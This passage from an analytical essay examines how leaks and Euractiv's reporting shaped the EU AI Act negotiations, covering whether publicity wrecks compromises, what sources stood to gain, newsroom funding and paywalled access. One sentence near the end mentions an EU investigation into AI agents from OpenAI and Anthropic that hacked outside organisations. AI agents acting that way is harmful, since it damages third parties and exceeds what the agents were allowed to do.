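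Euractiv was often first to report, and at least one professional body relied on it, but neither fact shows that its reporting changed any clause of the law. Bertuzzi's 2024 AI policy award from the group CAIDP Europe is evidence of his reputation among people who followed the subject closely, but not of what they did with the information.

### Whether publicity wrecks compromises

The institutions' main objection to early publication is that negotiators need room to make offers they may later withdraw. If a possible concession appears in the press, a government may come under pressure at home to rule it out. The Council used a version of this argument in December 2023 to refuse a request for papers on the EU's asylum reform. In its letter, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2024), it wrote that releasing governments' preliminary positions would "seriously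 undermine the negotiation strategy" of the presidency. The applicant replied that the papers had already gone to a "large and unpredictable number of people" in the governments and Parliament. He also pointed out that the negotiators had by then announced a deal.

The AI Act seems at first to disprove the objection. The full text was public for eleven days before all 27 governments approved it. There is no sign that its substance changed in that time, and Belgium, by Bertuzzi's account, refused to reopen it. The law firm Schönherr posted the 21 January version as *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), and the Danish parliament holds the Council of the EU's note submitting the final text to the ambassadors. Comparing the two would show any small changes in wording.

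But this was an easy test, because the negotiators had made their compromises in December and the objection is about publicity before that point. There was also little time for opposition to form. Kirsten Rulf complained that even government officials were short of time to read the text. Most readers outside government would have needed longer. If the vote had failed, the leak would have been only one possible cause, since France had opposed parts of the deal for months.

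The autumn of 2023 is a better test because the leaks came while the parties were still bargaining. At the third trilogue, in early October, the negotiators failed to agree on how to classify high-risk systems. Euractiv then published the presidency's possible concessions, and the negotiators agreed on classification at the next trilogue. The talks on foundation models, by contrast, collapsed three days after Euractiv reported the presidency's draft on 7 November.

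French and German objections are enough to explain the collapse without the leak. Both governments opposed the tiered approach itself, and they received the presidency's proposals through official channels. Publicity may still have helped companies organise against the draft, which would have strengthened the governments' resistance. Even so, the negotiators reached a deal on foundation models within a month and kept the two tiers.

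In 2018 the Council released six four-column documents on the copyright directive to an applicant while negotiations were still going on, according to the European Ombudsman. The directive became law the following year, so negotiators can evidently compromise on a controversial law even when outsiders can read their drafts.

Publicity could have the less visible drawback of leading negotiators to stop writing things down. In *De Capitani*, the General Court thought that publishing the table would leave them enough freedom, because they can talk privately before anyone enters a compromise in the fourth column. But the more sensitive the table becomes, the more reason they have to settle things in those conversations. Between the fourth and fifth trilogues on the AI Act, the presidency counted six technical meetings with Parliament, "as well as numerous informal contacts".

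## Whose interests the leaks served and who could read them

People who leak negotiating papers usually have a stake in the negotiations, and lobbyists are the readers best placed to act on a leak. Even if Euractiv's reports were mostly accurate, they may have helped insiders more than the public. No official is known to have complained publicly about the AI Act leaks, and there appears to be no published research on who was behind them, so the argument for treating them with caution has to rely on circumstantial evidence.

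### What the sources stood to gain

A negotiator who leaks the other side's demands can stir up opposition to them. Leaking a concession that the negotiator's own side is considering gives opponents of the concession time to stop it, and leaking a firm position makes it embarrassing to abandon later. Readers usually cannot tell from the document which purpose the leak served.

The official circulation of each document suggests who could have leaked it. The last column of this table is inferred from the parties' known positions and does not identify anyone.

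| Euractiv's report | Who had the information officially | Who could gain from publicity |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: the presidency's options paper | The 27 governments and officials of the EU institutions | Governments that disliked the concessions, or the presidency if it wanted to test reactions |
| 8 November: the rapporteurs' criteria for the most powerful models | Members of Parliament working on the law, and their staff | Members who wanted stricter or looser criteria |
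| 10 November: the breakdown of the technical meeting | The negotiators' staff in the room and the people they briefed | Parliament, the presidency and the governments that objected |
| 19 November: the French, German and Italian non-paper | Its three authors and the governments they sent it to | The authors if they wanted allies, or Parliament if it wanted to rally opposition |
| 22 January 2024: the full text | The governments and the institutions' negotiating teams | Opponents who wanted more scrutiny, or supporters who wanted the text to look final |

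The report of 10 November is the hardest to judge because it described a meeting rather than a document. Parliament's team could use the news to blame France and Germany for endangering the law, and the Spanish presidency could use it to warn governments that it needed more room to compromise. France and Germany might also have welcomed it as proof that they were serious. Since everyone in the room had a possible motive, this does not help to identify the source.

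Others confirmed the breakdown, but the claim that the whole law was at risk was a forecast, and everyone in a position to make it had an interest in how bad things looked. Even Kai Zenner, who gave his estimate under his own name, became much more hopeful within days.

A version of Euractiv's *Editorial Standards & Policies* from 2023 or early 2024 allowed reporters to withhold a source's name if Euractiv could not otherwise publish important facts and had no alternative source, or if naming the person would seriously endanger or harm them. An editor had to agree, and the reporter had to look for someone willing to speak on the record.

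These rules suit a leaked draft better than a quote from the unnamed Parliament official who called the non-paper "a declaration of war". The remark gave readers no new facts about the non-paper. It gave Parliament a memorable attack on three governments that nobody had to defend under their own name. The official may have risked their job by speaking, which could satisfy the second ground, but readers cannot tell.

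Sources have less room to slant a story when they leak documents. They choose which document to hand over and when, but cannot easily change its contents, and anyone can compare the report with the document once it is public. Most of the desk's AI Act disclosures from autumn 2023 were based on documents, and its accounts of the October and November notes match the versions the Council has since released.

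By mid-2024, Euractiv also had a policy of listing references under some articles, and stories based on leaks were among the most likely to have them. Before uploading an unpublished document, a reporter had to get the source's approval and might have to remove data that could identify the source. This precaution is reasonable because officials can lose their jobs over a leak, but it also lets a source who wants publicity without scrutiny ask Euractiv not to post the document.

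In his interview with Hendrix the day after the talks ended, Bertuzzi recalled that French and German ministers had called the text immature that week and asked negotiators not to rush. He thought such messages usually came from people who wanted to derail a law. He also said the biggest lobbyists in Brussels were national governments, not companies. In his view, the French start-up Mistral AI was an example of the most powerful lobbying, because a co-founder and former state secretary had direct access to President Macron and shaped France's position.

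This account of how the dispute worked was shrewd but close to Parliament's view. France and Germany also objected on principle to regulating the models themselves, and a reader who heard only about lobbying and delay could easily dismiss that objection. Euractiv's report on the non-paper did at least set out what the governments wanted instead.

Some weaknesses in leak-based reporting were unrelated to strategy. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that some sources were too exhausted to remember details they had discussed perhaps 12 hours earlier. He based his reports on working texts, which did not depend on sources' memories but could be out of date, as his figure for the highest fines was.

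### Who paid for the newsroom

Because its policy news was free, Euractiv needed money from elsewhere. In 2019, about a fifth of its income came from public sources, including the EU. Its standards page later listed income as 15% public and 85% private, and the mid-2024 version gave the same split. Private sources included commercial partnerships, sponsored content, events and a job site. Euractiv said no single private funder was dominant, but did not disclose how much each sponsor paid.

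Events were a large part of Euractiv's business. It held more than 70 in 2018, most of them sponsored, and many were workshops or debates that brought officials together with companies and campaign groups. In a sales brochure from about 2022, Euractiv also offered sponsored newsletters, "promoted opinion" articles and "thought leadership" interviews. It described its target audience as "niche and influential", with 100,000 people in Brussels who had a stake in EU policy and another 500,000 across Europe. The combined figure is equal to about one in 750 of the EU's population. Euractiv was offering sponsors access to largely the same people who could use its leaks in their work.

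This gave sponsors a reason to value the AI Act coverage, but it is not evidence that they shaped it. Euractiv's rules required journalists to deny advertisers favoured treatment and to refer any approach from them to the commercial team. Euractiv put material from advertisers on a light blue background and labelled it "Advertiser Content". Pieces by its own journalists that a sponsor or grant had made possible carried a "Supported" label and the funder's name. Readers could therefore check whether an AI Act story had a declared sponsor.

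Public funding raises a similar question. The projects on the standards page include AI4Trust, which develops AI tools against disinformation with money from the European Commission. The Commission's agriculture department was also paying for a project to raise awareness of the EU's farm policy. On a page for potential project partners, Euractiv called itself "a natural channel to disseminate EU policies". So the desk was covering an institution that helped to fund its employer. However, its best-known AI Act stories disclosed papers that the institutions had marked as restricted, something an institution is unlikely to pay a news outlet to do.

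No technology company is publicly known to have sponsored the desk's AI Act reporting, though some did sponsor Euractiv's competitors. Google was the presenting partner of Politico's 2023 technology summit and Vodafone the networking partner, according to the event listing on Qwoted. The speakers included Axel Voss, the member of Parliament Zenner worked for.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because much of this money is hard to trace. AlgorithmWatch's *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics* describes funding that technology companies give to European media without the recipients, amounts or contracts being public. The group, which investigates the effects of automated systems, says even journalists may not know whether their employer receives such funding.

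Bertuzzi told Hendrix that Big Tech had such a bad reputation in Brussels that its opposition to a measure could unite politicians behind it. He was just as blunt about Mistral's access to Macron. A newsroom protecting sponsors in the technology industry would probably have been more careful. But companies that wanted early warning of new duties had reason to like the reporting, whatever its tone, and nobody outside Euractiv can know which stories the desk decided not to pursue.

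### Free and paid access

Euractiv described its content as "accessible to all", and its AI Act stories from the autumn of 2023 and the leaked full text were free to read. The limits on who used them were mostly practical. Euractiv acknowledged on its standards page that its policy coverage was of most interest to people working in the field concerned, and few others would have had the time or training to read an 892-page negotiating table.

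Companies were also better able to act on what they read. A company with a Brussels office can send officials a proposed amendment the same day it reads about a draft, while a small charity may need a week to find someone who understands the clause. Campaign groups estimated that the technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, more than 50% above its level four years earlier (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). The groups also found that AI was the most lobbied subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

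A company with ample money and staff may not need a newspaper to learn about a draft. Some AI companies already knew what was in the presidency's options paper of October 2023, and Euractiv's report confirmed what they had heard or saved them a few phone calls. Without the report, a charity with no contacts in a ministry might not have learned of the plan at all. Free publication therefore probably narrowed the information gap between such companies and charities, though not the gap in money and staff.

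MLex is behind a paywall, and visitors without a subscription typically see only a short summary, so Bertuzzi's AI Act reporting there went first to people whose employers paid for it.

News of the breakdown of the Digital Omnibus talks in April 2026 still reached people without an MLex subscription. Parliament and the Council began negotiating on 28 April and gave up after 12 hours, early the next morning. MLex subscribers could read Bertuzzi's full report, and he posted a short summary for free. Bracy passed this on to the IAPP's readers in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, including Bertuzzi's account that the talks "broke down around 2 am".

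The dispute was over AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. Annex I of the AI Act lists these laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, while those in Section B fall mainly under their own product laws. Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B, and the Council refused. Brando Benifei, again one of Parliament's negotiators, opposed a complete move because it would replace one framework with "twelve separate compliance logics".

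Bracy's article gave companies that did not subscribe to MLex the information they needed most urgently. Without a deal, developers of high-risk systems such as recruitment software would still have to comply by 2 August 2026, although both institutions had already agreed to postpone that date. Readers also learned that talks would resume in about two weeks. They could not see what else Bertuzzi had told subscribers, but they knew the main disagreement and had time to contact a negotiator before the deal of 7 May.

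Readers without a subscription would have learned much less from Agence Europe. Its reporters had consulted a four-column document dated 15 April, and the free opening of *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* says that most of the agreed points were technical. The free text breaks off mid-sentence, before the details, so only subscribers could read what the leak showed about the bargaining. Other readers learned little more than that it was going well.

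Euractiv continued to cover the AI Act from non-public papers after Bertuzzi left. In mid-2024, according to a story summary on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, it had seen a document showing that the Commission expected to treat some AI components of connected devices, those for cybersecurity and emergency services, as high-risk. During the April 2026 breakdown, Bracy cited Euractiv's Maximilian Henning on the Greens' complaint that the centre-right European People's Party had sided with the right to delay the talks. He also quoted the Green negotiator Kim van Sparrentak, who called it a "German EPP coup". Her remark was as fierce as the "declaration of war" remark of 2023, but readers knew her name and party.

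Bertuzzi has since returned to writing for a general audience. His Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

Campaign groups now also offer a way around the paywalls. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report from Politico's subscription service. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the newsletter every two weeks. Readers get the news without paying, but a group with its own aims selects it.

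The data protection group noyb went further in September 2026 and published the leaked documents themselves. The documents concerned a separate proposal on data protection law, not the AI Act. In a draft compromise, the Irish presidency had suggested letting companies use personal data for AI much more freely. noyb's *KI*, a post in German with versions in other languages, links to Politico's paywalled article on the papers and to free copies of the Irish draft and the German government's comments.

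The story soon reached people outside the subscription services. By 7 October, *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) had raised the question of whether Ireland could be an honest broker and described protesters outside a reception Google hosted to mark the Irish presidency. Ireland's ties to the technology industry were already controversial, so the leak was only one reason for the criticism.

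noyb had as much of a stake as any government source. Its founder, Max Schrems, called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, and the group chose documents that supported its campaign. But it posted the draft beside the accusation, so a reader who thought Schrems was exaggerating could check the wording without buying a subscription.
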